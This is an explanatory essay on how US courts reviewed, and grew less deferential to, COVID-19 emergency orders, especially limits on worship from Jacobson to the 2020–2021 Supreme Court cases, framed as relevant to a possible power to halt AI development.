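# How Courts Became Less Deferential to COVID-19 Emergency Orders, and What That Implies for Powers to Halt AI Development

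## How American courts review emergency orders

In the spring of 2020, US governors and local officials responded to COVID-19 with emergency orders that closed businesses, limited gatherings and told people to stay at home. Churches, shop owners and others sued. The US Supreme Court at first left limits on worship services in place, but in November 2020 it began to block them, and some justices wrote that the period of tolerance was over. This tolerance is called deference, which means that a court accepts officials' judgment on facts or policy where it might have judged differently. If deference declines as a crisis goes on, that matters for other emergency powers, such as a possible "halt power" to order AI developers to stop training, running or releasing models. Whoever drafts a halt power would want to know how long judges are likely to accept its use.

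### Who had the power to close things

Each American state has a general power to protect health and safety, known as the police power. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a U.S. Supreme Court smallpox case still often cited in public-health law, that the states did not surrender this power when they joined the Union. A state legislature can therefore impose a quarantine without a grant of authority from the federal Constitution, as long as the quarantine does not violate the Constitution.

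Congress and the president have no general power of that kind. Whatever they do must rest on a power that the Constitution grants, expressly or by implication, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. Harlan wrote that the health of the people of Massachusetts did not ordinarily concern the national government. But when the federal government uses a power it does have, its rules override conflicting state rules.

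This is a large part of why the orders of March 2020 came from governors, mayors and health officers rather than from Washington. The governors mostly relied on general emergency and disaster statutes, many from the 1960s and 1970s, which let a governor declare an emergency and issue binding orders while it lasts. In New York, Governor Andrew Cuomo declared a disaster emergency on March 7. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom told residents on March 19 to stay at home. *Jacobson 2.0*, by the legal scholars Steiner-Dillon and Ryan, reports that officials often shut non-essential businesses, closed universities, museums and churches, suspended elective medical procedures, and required distancing or masks in public. Governors who closed some places as non-essential had to leave others open, and those lists of exceptions later mattered a great deal in court.

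A person who sued could argue that the governor had exceeded the powers granted by state statute, or that the order violated a right under the federal Constitution. For the constitutional argument, judges in 2020 relied on Jacobson v. Massachusetts, a Supreme Court decision from 1905.

### The five-dollar fine

Smallpox broke out in Boston in May 1901 and also spread through neighboring Cambridge. Boston had more than 1,500 cases and almost 300 deaths by March 1903, when doctors reported the last cases, according to the law professor Daniel Farber's *The Long Shadow of Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (2020). A Massachusetts statute let a local board of health require free vaccination for all inhabitants if the board thought it necessary for public health or safety. Adults who refused had to pay a five-dollar penalty. The statute exempted children whom a doctor certified as unfit for vaccination,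 but had no such exception for adults. On February 27, 1902, the Cambridge board found that smallpox was present and increasing, and ordered vaccination for all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1, 1897.

Henning Jacobson, a Swedish Lutheran minister, was one of six people prosecuted for refusing vaccination. He said that a childhood vaccination had caused him long and extreme suffering, and that he had seen a similar result in his son. At trial he offered to prove that vaccination quite often did serious and permanent harm, that it occasionally killed, and that no test could show in advance whom it would hurt. The judge ruled this evidence immaterial. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him five dollars and ordered him held until he paid.

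Jacobson took the case to the Supreme Court with a lawyer whom the Massachusetts Anti-Compulsory Vaccination Society had helped to choose. He relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. He argued that compulsory vaccination was "unreasonable, arbitrary and oppressive" and violated a free person's right to care for his own body as he thought best. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two.

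Harlan, writing for the majority, began from the premise that liberty had never meant freedom from all restraint. Officials could hold a healthy-looking traveler on a ship where yellow fever had appeared until the danger of spreading it had passed, and the army could draft a man and make him risk being shot. Somebody had to decide how to respond to an epidemic, and a legislature could reasonably leave that to a local board of health. Harlan thought most of Jacobson's medical evidence was just the general case against vaccination. The legislature had known that medical opinion was divided, and he considered it the legislature's job, not a jury's, to choose between the theories.

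That left judges a narrow role. They could strike down a health law, Harlan wrote, only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to protecting the public, or if it was "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion of rights". The first test concerns the link between the law and its purpose, and a weak link is enough to pass. The second test protects rights, but only against violations so obvious that nobody could dispute them.

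Harlan did accept that a community might use its power against particular people so arbitrarily, or go so far beyond what safety reasonably required, that courts would have to step in. His example was an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. Forcing it on such a person would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree". Jacobson had not offered to prove that he was in that condition when he received the board's order.

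*Jacobson* supports deference to a governor's pandemic order less clearly than many judges assumed in 2020. The Court deferred primarily to a legislature, which had chosen vaccination as the measure and left the board to decide when and where the danger required it. In March 2020, governors chose both the measures and when to impose them. Harlan set no time limit on the deference, but he relied on the undisputed fact that smallpox was prevalent and increasing when the board acted.

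Farber concludes that Harlan did not think of the *Jacobson* test as a rule for epidemics. Parts of the opinion suggest otherwise, since Harlan wrote of epidemics, "the pressure of great dangers", and towns where smallpox was prevalent. But he adapted the test from *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a case about a state ban on alcohol, and worded it to cover laws on public morals too. Two months after *Jacobson*, the Court struck down a sixty-hour limit on bakers' working week in *Lochner v. New York*, and Harlan quoted the same test in his dissent to argue that the limit should stand. That dissent is hard to explain if he meant the test for emergencies in particular. Many lower courts in 2020 still read *Jacobson* as a special rule for health emergencies, and the dispute over that reading lasted most of the year.

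Courts can uphold almost anything under a test this loose. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilization of people a state deemed mentally unfit. He reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilization. Steiner-Dillon and Ryan point out that *Jacobson* was the only case he cited for that principle.

### Two standards of review

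Steiner-Dillon and Ryan note that in 1905 the Court had not yet applied any provision of the Bill of Rights to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Although Jacobson was a minister, he had no First Amendment claim to bring, because the Court did not extend the guarantee of free exercise of religion to the states until *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940). The Court also did not yet have its present standards of review, the tests a court uses to decide whether a measure that burdens a right is lawful. Those took shape after 1937, when the justices largely stopped second-guessing economic regulation and began to protect the Bill of Rights more closely.

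Under the lenient standard, called rational basis review, a court upholds a measure if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, even if the measure is unwise or a milder one would have worked. Farber writes that few if any economic laws failed this test once the Court had adopted it. The standard applies to most regulation of business and work, so it will normally apply when a restaurant owner challenges a closure order. The size of the owner's loss does not by itself change the standard.

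Strict scrutiny is the hardest test. The government must show a compelling aim and narrowly tailored means, which in practice requires explaining why a less burdensome rule would not work. Courts apply it when the government classifies people by race, restricts speech because of its content, or singles out religion. Other tests fall in between, such as the one for laws that treat men and women differently, and in 2020 abortion still had its own test. For emergency orders, the choice between the lenient test and the strict one often nearly decides the case. Almost anyone would agree that slowing a deadly virus is a compelling aim, so under strict scrutiny the argument is about tailoring, and the government must justify why it chose a particular limit and why it applied that limit to particular people.

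### When a general rule burdens religion

A ban on large indoor gatherings stops a congregation from meeting even though it doesn't mention religion. Before 2020, the standard for reviewing such a ban came mainly from two cases, one about peyote and one about animal sacrifice.

A private drug rehabilitation organization in Oregon fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogen, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. The state then refused them unemployment benefits because they had been dismissed for misconduct. Under an earlier line of cases, starting with *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), a state needed a compelling reason to substantially burden a religious practice. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply that test to a general criminal ban. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that religious belief does not excuse anyone from a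 neutral law of general applicability, since otherwise each believer could become "a law unto himself" and judges would have to weigh how central a practice is to a faith. He listed compulsory vaccination among the duties from which people might otherwise claim exemption. As a result, a neutral, general law gets rational basis review even when it heavily burdens worship.

Scalia recognized one exception, for states that have a system of individual exemptions. Such a state may not refuse to extend the system to religious hardship without a compelling reason. The unemployment rules in the older cases were an example, because they let officials excuse people who left a job for "good cause", which meant judging each person's reasons.

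The second case began in 1987, when a Santeria church leased land in Hialeah, Florida. Santeria is a religion of West African and Cuban origin in which animal sacrifice is a principal form of devotion. The city council called an emergency session, and its president asked, "What can we do to prevent the Church from opening?" The council then passed ordinances against ritual killing, with definitions and exceptions that left nearly all other killing of animals lawful, including hunting, pest control, kosher slaughter and ordinary butchery.

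In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Hialeah's ordinances, and Justice Anthony Kennedy explained when a law fails the *Smith* conditions. A law is not neutral if its object is to restrict a practice because of its religious motivation, and judges may consider how the law works as well as its wording. It is not generally applicable if the government pursues its aims only against religious conduct and leaves alone secular conduct that causes similar harm. Hialeah said it was worried about animal remains in public places, but it had passed no general rule on disposing of them. A law that fails either condition must survive strict scrutiny, and these ordinances clearly did not.

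Most laws fall somewhere between these two. Even Oregon's drug law, which Scalia called an across-the-board prohibition, had an exception for prescribed drugs, while Hialeah's exceptions covered almost everybody except the church. Pandemic orders were in the middle because they limited churches along with theaters and lecture halls but let groceries and banks stay open. A ruling on such an order depends on which comparator the court chooses, meaning the permitted activity it compares with the restricted one to see whether officials treat the two equally. Neither the Oregon nor the Hialeah decision established how judges should choose a comparator, and the worship rulings of 2020 and 2021 depended on that choice.

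The question is still partly open. In April 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case about Catholic preschools that Colorado excludes from its universal preschool program because of their admissions rules. It declined a request to reconsider *Smith*, according to the National Constitution Center's *Public funding for religious preschools to face First Amendment test*. One of the two questions it accepted, as reprinted by the law blog Religion Clause (2026), is what a challenger must show to prove that a law lacks general applicability. The National Association of Counties, in its *St. Mary’s Catholic Parish v. Roy*, says the result could affect public health, among other fields.

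### Rulings made in a hurry

Nearly three years passed between the Cambridge board's order and the Supreme Court's judgment. Farber notes that by then smallpox had left the city and the order was likely no longer in force, so Jacobson may well have avoided vaccination. The Court still had his conviction and fine to review. But when a church sues to hold services next Sunday, officials may change or withdraw the order within weeks, and the case can then become moot, leaving the court nothing to decide.

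Most of the pandemic cases concerned interim relief, a temporary order that blocks or restores a measure while a lawsuit continues. A plaintiff first asks a trial judge for a preliminary injunction. Under the usual test, the judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, then weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest. The loser can go to an appeals court and then to the Supreme Court, where the application goes to a single justice, who may refer it to all nine. Lawyers call these applications the emergency docket. The justices usually decide them from written filings, without a hearing, and often give no reasons.

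The standard an applicant must meet at the Supreme Court depends on who won in the lower courts. If a lower court has blocked a state's order, the state asks for a stay, which suspends that court's ruling. If the lower courts have refused to block the order, the challenger must ask the Supreme Court for an injunction, which is much harder to get. Chief Justice John Roberts explained the difference in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, decided on May 29, 2020, when a California church sought relief from an attendance cap of 25 percent of capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. He wrote that an injunction grants something the lower courts have withheld, so the justices issue one only where the legal rights are "indisputably clear", and even then sparingly.

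The church lost by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, thought the church had met even this standard. Of the five justices in the majority, only Roberts gave reasons, in a three-page opinion. He wrote that the limits appeared consistent with the First Amendment, and he cited *Jacobson* for the point that the Constitution mainly entrusts the people's health to politically accountable state officials. He also wrote that a finding of "indisputably clear" illegality was quite improbable, especially while officials were still "actively shaping their response to changing facts on the ground". It is hard to tell from this opinion alone how much of the result was due to deference to California and how much to the strictness of the standard.

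## What deference means and whether an emergency suspends ordinary review

Roberts's opinion is hard to interpret partly because lawyers use "deference" to mean several things. In *Public Health Deference* (2023), Brian Hutler follows the law professor Paul Horwitz in distinguishing deference, where a judge sets her own judgment aside, from merely giving a health officer's opinion some extra weight. This definition doesn't specify which judgment she sets aside, and in the pandemic cases there were four possibilities.

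Suppose a governor caps indoor gatherings at fifty people and a church sues. The health department says the virus spreads most easily where people sit together indoors for an hour or more, and the church has an expert who disagrees. If the judge accepts the department's account without settling the dispute herself, she defers on the facts. Setting the cap at fifty also requires deciding how many infections are worth risking for the sake of ordinary life, which no study can settle. If the judge accepts the governor's decision, she defers on policy.

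Now suppose the cap exempts restaurants. Ordinary law on religious freedom might then require strict scrutiny. A judge who applies a more lenient test because of the epidemic lowers the standard of review. A judge might also think the cap is probably unlawful but decline to block it before trial, because people could die if she lifts it and is wrong.

She can do any one of these without the others. She might believe everything the department says about indoor air and still strike down the cap, because restaurants pose the same risk and the governor hasn't explained why they are exempt. She might apply strict scrutiny, conclude that the church will probably win, and leave the cap in force until trial. She might apply the most lenient test and block the cap at once, if the governor's emails show that he wanted to close one particular congregation.

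Lowering the standard has the widest effect, because courts already defer on policy under rational basis review but mostly don't under strict scrutiny. It was also what judges disagreed about. Wendy Parmet's *The COVID Cases* (2020) examined opinions on abortion, speech and worship from March 21 to May 29, 2020. No court questioned the pandemic's seriousness, and all accepted that the state had an important interest in public health. They disagreed on how to reconcile that interest with constitutional rights. Parmet included only opinions that cited *Jacobson*, so her survey leaves out judges who ignored the case, including one who started the main dispute of the spring.

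### *In re Abbott*

On March 22, 2020, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered doctors to postpone every surgery and procedure that was not immediately medically necessary. He wanted to save hospital beds and protective equipment. The order ran through April 21, and violators faced up to a $1,000 fine or 180 days in jail. Texas applied it to abortion, which was a constitutional right until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. In 2020, a state could not ban abortion before a fetus was viable, and a lesser restriction was unconstitutional if it placed an "undue burden" on the woman.

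Abortion providers sued, and on March 30 a federal trial judge blocked the order as applied to them. The judge agreed that Texas faced its worst public health emergency in over a century and that the order, as written, was within the governor's emergency power. But he thought it amounted to a ban on abortion. He declined to speculate about whether the Supreme Court's abortion cases contained an unstated exception for national emergencies, and he did not mention *Jacobson*.

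Eight days later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered him to withdraw his ruling. It used a writ of mandamus, which appeals courts reserve for extraordinary errors by a lower judge. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote for the two-to-one majority in *In re Abbott* (2020) that "all constitutional rights may be reasonably restricted to combat a public health emergency." He limited judicial review in a health emergency to Harlan's two-part test from 1905. Judges may ask whether a measure has basic exceptions for extreme cases and whether the health reason is a pretext, but not whether the measure is wise or will work. Duncan added in a footnote that the same analysis would apply to a limit on large gatherings for worship.

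This is the suspension doctrine, the view that a health emergency replaces the ordinary tests with one very lenient test. Duncan kept part of the ordinary abortion test, and he faulted the trial judge for failing to weigh the order's burdens against its benefits, as the abortion cases required. But he added Harlan's language to that test too, so the providers would have to show that the burdens exceeded the benefits "beyond question", which hardly anyone could do in the first weeks of a new disease.

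Duncan relied heavily on the order's expiry date. Because the order would end in about two weeks, he called it "a delay, not a ban". The providers replied that nobody knew how long the emergency would last, and that for many women the delay would be permanent. Duncan answered that this uncertainty only strengthened the case for extraordinary measures. That answer is weak, because if the expiry date makes the order acceptable, it matters a good deal whether the governor can issue another one when it expires.

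The trial judge issued a narrower ruling on April 9 that exempted certain categories of abortion. According to Justia's summary of the second *In re Abbott* ruling (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that he had again failed to apply the *Jacobson* framework. Hutler writes that most abortions were nearly impossible to obtain in Texas until April 22. The Eighth Circuit took the same approach as the Fifth Circuit to an order in Arkansas.

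The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, by contrast, let most abortions go ahead in Ohio, Tennessee and Alabama, and the Eleventh found that Alabama's limits could fail even under Harlan's own wording. Still, over the following months dozens of courts used suspension reasoning to uphold business closures, stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings and travel. Steiner-Dillon and Ryan surveyed the constitutional challenges to state orders and found that judges varied substantially in how they tried to reconcile *Jacobson* with the century of constitutional law that followed it.

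### What Roberts wrote in May

*South Bay* reached the Supreme Court seven weeks after *In re Abbott*. The San Diego church wanted to hold services on Pentecost Sunday, May 31, without California's attendance cap. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, had turned the church down by two votes to one. In the excerpt from its opinion in Religlaw's *9th Circuit Church Loses Challenge to California COVID-19 Order*, the court first states the ordinary rule from the Hialeah case, then stresses that the disease was often fatal and had no known cure.

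Roberts voted with Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan to deny the injunction. The Supreme Court's docket lists Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh as the four who would have granted it. Alito did not join Kavanaugh's dissent or write his own. Only Roberts explained his vote to deny the injunction, so the other four justices' reasons for denying it are unknown.

Roberts first reasoned that California treated worship services no worse than comparable secular gatherings. The state applied similar or harsher limits to lectures, concerts, films, spectator sports and plays, where large groups sit close together for a long time. It was more lenient only with activities he considered dissimilar, such as grocery shopping, banking and doing laundry. Ordinary free-exercise law calls for this kind of comparison even when there is no epidemic.

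He next wrote that when to lift a restriction on a particular activity is "a dynamic and fact-intensive matter subject to reasonable disagreement". He would leave such questions to state officials because judges lack the training to assess public health and because voters cannot remove judges. These reasons support different kinds of deference. Judges' lack of expertise is a reason to accept what officials say about how a virus spreads, while officials' accountability to voters is a reason to accept their decision about how much risk to run, even if a judge understands the virus well.

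His last reason was that the case was at an early stage, which he thought strengthened his other reasons. In the concurrence, he therefore deferred on both facts and policy and was reluctant to intervene early, but he did not say that the emergency changed the standard of review.

Kavanaugh's dissent accepted part of this. He had no doubt that California had a compelling interest in fighting the disease, and he wrote that the state had "substantial room to draw lines, especially in an emergency". But he objected to the 25 percent cap on churches because it did not apply to factories, offices, supermarkets, restaurants, hair salons, florists or cannabis dispensaries, and the church had agreed to follow the distancing and hygiene rules that applied to them. Quoting a Sixth Circuit opinion, he asked why people could safely walk down a grocery aisle "but not a pew". He therefore applied strict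 scrutiny and asked for a compelling reason for the difference. In his view, California could have imposed the same distancing rules or a reasonable cap on everybody.

Both justices were willing to defer on many things, and neither mentioned the suspension doctrine. They disagreed about which businesses resembled a church service. Roberts never replied to Kavanaugh's list of businesses, and his own examples left out restaurants, the hardest on that list to distinguish from a church service because people sit together unmasked for a long time.

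### A hundred citations

Lower courts treated the *South Bay* concurrence as binding, although a concurrence by one justice, attached to an unexplained order, has no binding force. Josh Blackman reports in *The "Essential" Free Exercise Clause* that more than one hundred judges relied on it over the next six months, though elsewhere in the article he counts cases rather than judges. Churches had won several cases before *South Bay*, but he writes that they consistently lost afterwards.

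Judges also cited the concurrence in disputes unrelated to worship. Blackman's list includes mail-in voting, gun shops, quarantine, mask rules, prison conditions, food assistance and evictions. Courts cited the concurrence in ruling against dance clubs, a billiards hall and a chuck wagon race.

The total overstates how much deference the opinion caused, because Blackman's notes include several kinds of citation. Some judges deciding whether to release sick or elderly prisoners cited *South Bay* only to describe the pandemic, and a number of them granted release. A Connecticut court cited the opinion but still ruled for gun owners. The worship cases are better evidence of influence, since nearly every court used Roberts's reasoning and ruled against the congregation.

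A Seventh Circuit case from Illinois shows what following Roberts could involve. Two churches had challenged a ten-person cap on services. Judge Frank Easterbrook applied *Smith*, the peyote case, and asked which secular activities were most like worship. Like Roberts, he chose concerts and movies. He conceded that warehouse workers might face much the same risk as worshippers, but he accepted the state's view that supplies of food and medicine had to continue, while churches "can feed the spirit in other ways." Blackman objects that judges should not decide whether a service on a screen is good enough, and a believer could understandably be offended. Easterbrook deferred to the state on policy, but he did so within the ordinary standard of review and did not suspend it.

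### Two readings of one sentence

In November 2020 the Court blocked New York's limits on worship, and Gorsuch and Roberts argued about what Roberts's earlier concurrence had meant. Gorsuch (2020), in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, began, "Government is not free to disregard the First Amendment in times of crisis." He accused Roberts of reviving *Jacobson*, which other judges then mistook for permission to override the Constitution during a pandemic. He also wrote that the concurrence's rationale had expired by then.

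Hutler sets out three reasons Gorsuch gave why *Jacobson* did not justify departing from the normal tests in an emergency. First, Harlan had essentially applied rational basis review, which was the normal test for the claim in front of him. Second, Henning Jacobson had relied on a right to bodily integrity, which, unlike religious exercise, the Constitution does not mention. Third, the burden on him was modest. This last reason is strong on the facts, because Jacobson could pay five dollars and stay unvaccinated, while congregations had no option to pay a small fee and meet.

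Those are good arguments against *In re Abbott*, but they apply to Roberts only if he had said something like what Duncan said. Roberts answered in dissent that he had quoted *Jacobson* in a single sentence, about who is mainly responsible for public health. He wrote that this proposition should be uncontroversial, and that Gorsuch had to look beyond the words to find something to attack.

The text mostly supports Roberts. The words he quoted come from a passage after Harlan's lenient test, where Harlan was explaining that health is a matter for the states rather than the national government. Roberts stretched that passage by applying a point about states and the national government to officials and judges, but he did not borrow the test. For giving officials especially broad latitude, he relied on a 1974 case about sentencing drug addicts, which did not involve an emergency. He also examined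 California's comparators before he mentioned *Jacobson*, a step he could have skipped if the emergency had replaced the ordinary test.

Roberts's later conduct supports the same conclusion. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2020), in *The Supreme Court Bars Cuomo's Pandemic Limits On Houses of Worship*, quotes Roberts's statement that New York's restrictions "raise serious concerns under the Constitution" and differed from California's. It would be hard to have such concerns under Duncan's test about a limit on crowds at the height of an epidemic.

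Gorsuch had a better case about the opinion's effects. Blackman points out that Roberts cited neither *Smith* nor the Hialeah decision, so a busy trial judge could easily read the concurrence as a general instruction to defer to governors, and many apparently did. But the concurrence cannot have started the practice, because Duncan had announced the suspension doctrine on April 7, and every opinion in Parmet's survey cited *Jacobson* on or before the day Roberts wrote.

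### The case against suspension

Law professors Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argued against the whole approach in *Coronavirus, Civil Liberties, and the Courts*, published in the Harvard Law Review in July 2020. Ilya Somin, a law professor who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, sets out three objections.

One objection is that suspending ordinary review assumes a crisis will be short and rights will return soon. COVID-19 might last for years, and governments might lift restrictions and then impose them again, in which case a supposedly temporary rule could become the normal one. This objection applies directly to *In re Abbott*, because Duncan's test is the same in the tenth month of an epidemic as in the third week. The lenient test applies as long as the disease threatens society. A judge who accepted it in April because the emergency was new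 would need a reason outside the test to stop applying it.

They also denied that suspension was necessary, as its defenders assume, to keep courts from crippling the government's response. The ordinary tests already take an emergency into account, because a deadly epidemic makes the government's reasons much stronger. Somin thought the early rulings supported this. Courts that applied normal review had upheld the challenged measures, struck down limited parts of them, or told the governor to get the legislature's approval. That was a fair summary in June 2020, when his review appeared. It became less accurate for worship limits, which the Supreme Court began to block five months later under what it described as ordinary free-exercise law.

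Wiley and Vladeck's main objection is that officials are most likely to abuse power in an emergency, and that courts may be the only institution able to stop them. The standard example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast because it trusted the military's account of the danger. Wiley and Vladeck add that officials who expect real questions in court have a reason to gather better evidence and explain themselves more carefully.

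Defenders of deference usually reply that judges know nothing about epidemics. Somin answers that most governors don't either. Governors take advice from experts, and judges can hear the same experts as witnesses. This is a strong argument against deference on facts, but a weaker one against deference on policy, where defenders argue that voters can punish a governor for choosing badly.

In *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*, Mok and Posner (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from Wiley and Vladeck, arguing that courts should defer more in emergencies. They studied federal rulings on nonreligious challenges to public health orders. Republican appointees were more likely to favor challengers who claimed gun or property rights, and Democratic appointees were more likely to favor those who claimed abortion rights. If the outcome depends on who appointed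 the judge, closer review may do less to protect rights than to replace a governor's politics with a judge's. Hutler also worries that governments expecting to be sued over every order will hesitate while people die.

But the pattern could equally be an argument against deference, because a judge who can choose between a lenient test and an ordinary one has an extra way to reach the result she prefers. The abortion rulings of April 2020 look at least somewhat like examples of this. Somin, who opposes special deference to anyone, notes that left and right had nearly swapped positions since the war on terror, when conservatives asked courts to trust the government and liberals objected.

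Hutler argues that courts should defer to a pandemic policy only if the government can show that it decided openly, justified the policy in public, consulted the people affected and remained accountable for the result. Few governments can consult anybody in the first week of an epidemic, but most can by the sixth month, so under this test a government that used the time well might deserve more deference later than at the start.

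### Leaving an order in place for now

*Emergency Relief During Emergencies* (Vladeck 2022) takes a position between these camps. It still holds that an emergency does not make an unlawful policy lawful, and that judges should give officials the same deference as usual when deciding whether a policy is lawful. But most of the pandemic rulings concerned interim relief, where a judge is also supposed to weigh the harms on each side. Vladeck thinks courts should take seriously what officials say about the harm of blocking a policy, and he reads Roberts's remark about the stage of the case in this way.

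Under his approach, a judge reviewing the cap of fifty can write that the church will probably win but leave the cap in place for now. She does not have to call the cap lawful, and she avoids setting a lenient precedent that the next governor could use.

Vladeck complains that the Supreme Court stopped doing this weighing. In January 2022 it blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to mandate vaccination or regular testing. The government said the rule would save over 6,500 lives, and the challengers said it would cost them billions of dollars and cause hundreds of thousands of workers to leave. The Court's unsigned opinion said, "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs." Vladeck calls this stunning, because weighing tradeoffs is precisely the Court's role when it considers a request for interim relief. He criticizes Mok and Posner for a related mistake, which is to count interim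 rulings as verdicts on legality because a plaintiff's chance of winning is one of the factors courts consider.

The weakness of his proposal is that "for now" can last a long time. He says that a federal ban on evictions could have stayed in force for months or even years if the Court had weighed the harms properly. Blackman made a similar point about Roberts: disputes over lockdown orders are nearly always urgent and arise while the facts are changing, so a rule for urgent cases covers almost all of them. A congregation that probably has the law on its side could lose its Sunday services for an entire epidemic and win its case only after the epidemic ends. Kavanaugh treated the loss of even one Pentecost service as irreparable harm.

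A judge should weigh the harms again as they change. When Roberts wrote, there was no vaccine or effective treatment, and a judge who lifted a limit by mistake might have caused many deaths. Once officials know more about how a disease spreads, or have a vaccine, the same weighing can favor the challenger, even if the law and the judge's respect for officials have not changed.

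## The equal-treatment test that ended deference on worship limits

The justices who blocked New York's limits on worship in November 2020 mostly compared churches with shops, and spent little time weighing harms in the way Vladeck recommends. By April 2021 they had turned that comparison into a general rule that made it very hard for a state to keep a tighter limit on worship if it had reopened its shops first.

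### Ten people in a thousand-seat church

In October 2020, Governor Cuomo designated red, orange and yellow zones in parts of Brooklyn and Queens. Red zones covered areas where infections had spiked, orange zones surrounded them, and yellow zones lay further out. A house of worship could admit the lower of 10 people or 25 percent of its capacity in a red zone, the lower of 25 people or 33 percent in an orange zone, and 50 percent in a yellow zone. A church with a thousand seats could therefore admit 10 people in a red zone, 25 in an orange zone and 500 in a yellow zone.

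The Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel of America, an Orthodox Jewish organization, both sued. Almost all of the 26 diocese churches immediately affected by the order had at least 500 seats, and two had more than 1,000. Both groups said they had held services at 25 or 33 percent of capacity for months without an outbreak, and New York did not contradict them. The red-zone cap of ten people was a particular problem for Orthodox Jews, whose quorum for prayer is ten men. Gorsuch pointed out that the cap might in practice exclude every woman.

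On November 25, the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the fixed caps while the lawsuits continued. Amy Coney Barrett, who had replaced Ginsburg the month before, joined Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh in the majority. Their unsigned opinion applied strict scrutiny because New York put no cap on the businesses it called essential. In a red zone, an acupuncturist, a campground or a microelectronics plant could admit any number of people. In an orange zone, even non-essential businesses could set their own limits. A health department official had testified that a large store in Brooklyn might have hundreds of shoppers on a given day, while a church nearby could admit only 10 or 25 people. Cuomo had said that factories and schools contributed to the spread, but he treated both less harshly than churches.

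New York therefore had to show that its limit was narrowly tailored, and the majority thought it had not come close to doing so. The state could have tied the limit to the size of the building. The majority also found it hard to believe that admitting an eleventh person to a 1,000-seat church was more dangerous than the other activities New York allowed.

New York instead compared worship with movie theaters, concert venues and sports arenas. It had closed those entirely, so it argued that it treated worship better than the secular gatherings most like it. The trial judge in the diocese's case had heard witnesses and agreed. Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this should have settled the matter under Roberts's approach in May. She thought New York's case was stronger than California's, because California had only treated churches and theaters alike. Kavanaugh answered that a state cannot defend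 a limit on worship by pointing to secular businesses it treats just as badly or worse, and that it has to explain why it doesn't treat worship as well as the businesses it favors.

Roberts had compared church services only with the gatherings most like them, such as theater performances. Under Kavanaugh's approach, the limits on theaters don't matter, and the state has to justify treating any business better than churches.

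The majority's argument about building size is strong. Ten people is a quarter of a 40-seat chapel and one percent of a 1,000-seat church, and New York never explained why both should have the same cap. Its argument about risk is weaker. Sotomayor cited medical testimony that the virus spreads best when many people sit together indoors, talking and singing, for a long time. The majority replied that the applicants had had no outbreaks, but the lack of outbreaks in some congregations is weak evidence of how dangerous services are in general.

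The caps were also harder to defend than the five-to-four vote suggests. Two of the four dissenters, Sotomayor and Kagan, firmly defended New York's rules. Breyer said only that a violation was "far from clear". Roberts called the caps "unduly restrictive" and thought they might well be unconstitutional, but he saw no need to act at once because Cuomo had by then moved the applicants into yellow zones.

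### California's ban on indoor services

The San Diego church that had lost in May returned to court in the winter. By then California had a system of tiered restrictions, and most of the state was in Tier 1, the strictest. Most shops there could open at 25 percent of capacity, and some other businesses at 50 percent or more. Worship had to take place outdoors, where the state did not limit attendance. California was apparently the only state that banned all indoor services.

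On February 5, 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to block the indoor ban. California could still cap indoor services at 25 percent of capacity and forbid singing and chanting. The church could return to the trial court with evidence that the state applied those two rules unevenly. Thomas and Gorsuch would have blocked all three restrictions. Alito would have given California 30 days to prove that nothing milder than the cap and the singing ban would work as well. Kagan, Breyer and Sotomayor would have left all the restrictions in place.

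Roberts voted to lift the ban. In a short concurrence, he wrote that he saw no basis for overriding California's conclusion that singing indoors raises the risk of infection. But he did not defer to its decision that the number of people who could safely worship in "the most cavernous cathedral is zero". He thought that decision came from too little consideration of the worshippers' interests, not from expertise. In May he had treated judges' independence from voters as a reason for restraint. He now added that the Constitution entrusts people's rights to judges because they have life tenure.

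The two surviving rules also applied outside worship services. Most shops had the same 25 percent cap, and California had also banned singing at private gatherings, schools and restaurants. Barrett, joined by Kavanaugh, wrote that the record left it unclear whether the singing ban applied to everybody. She added that the rule would not be neutral if a chorister could sing in a Hollywood studio but not in her church. Gorsuch thought the record already showed that the studios were exempt.

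Kagan's dissent disputed the comparison with shops. California had moved political meetings, lectures, plays and restaurant meals outdoors along with worship. Its experts had explained that shoppers spend less time close to other people. Film studios had to test employees up to three times a week, which a congregation could hardly do. California's hospitals were nearly full, and more than 3,500 residents had died of the virus in the previous week. Kagan asked whether the majority disbelieved the science or thought that "even the best science must give way."

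Gorsuch accepted the state's account that crowds, closeness, long contact and singing may spread the virus, but did not think it justified a total ban on indoor worship. He noted that some people go to church to pray alone or to confess, and that manicurists sit close to their customers for a long time. He also asked why California had not tried a time limit, masks or plexiglass barriers before it imposed the ban.

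### Four households and a hair salon

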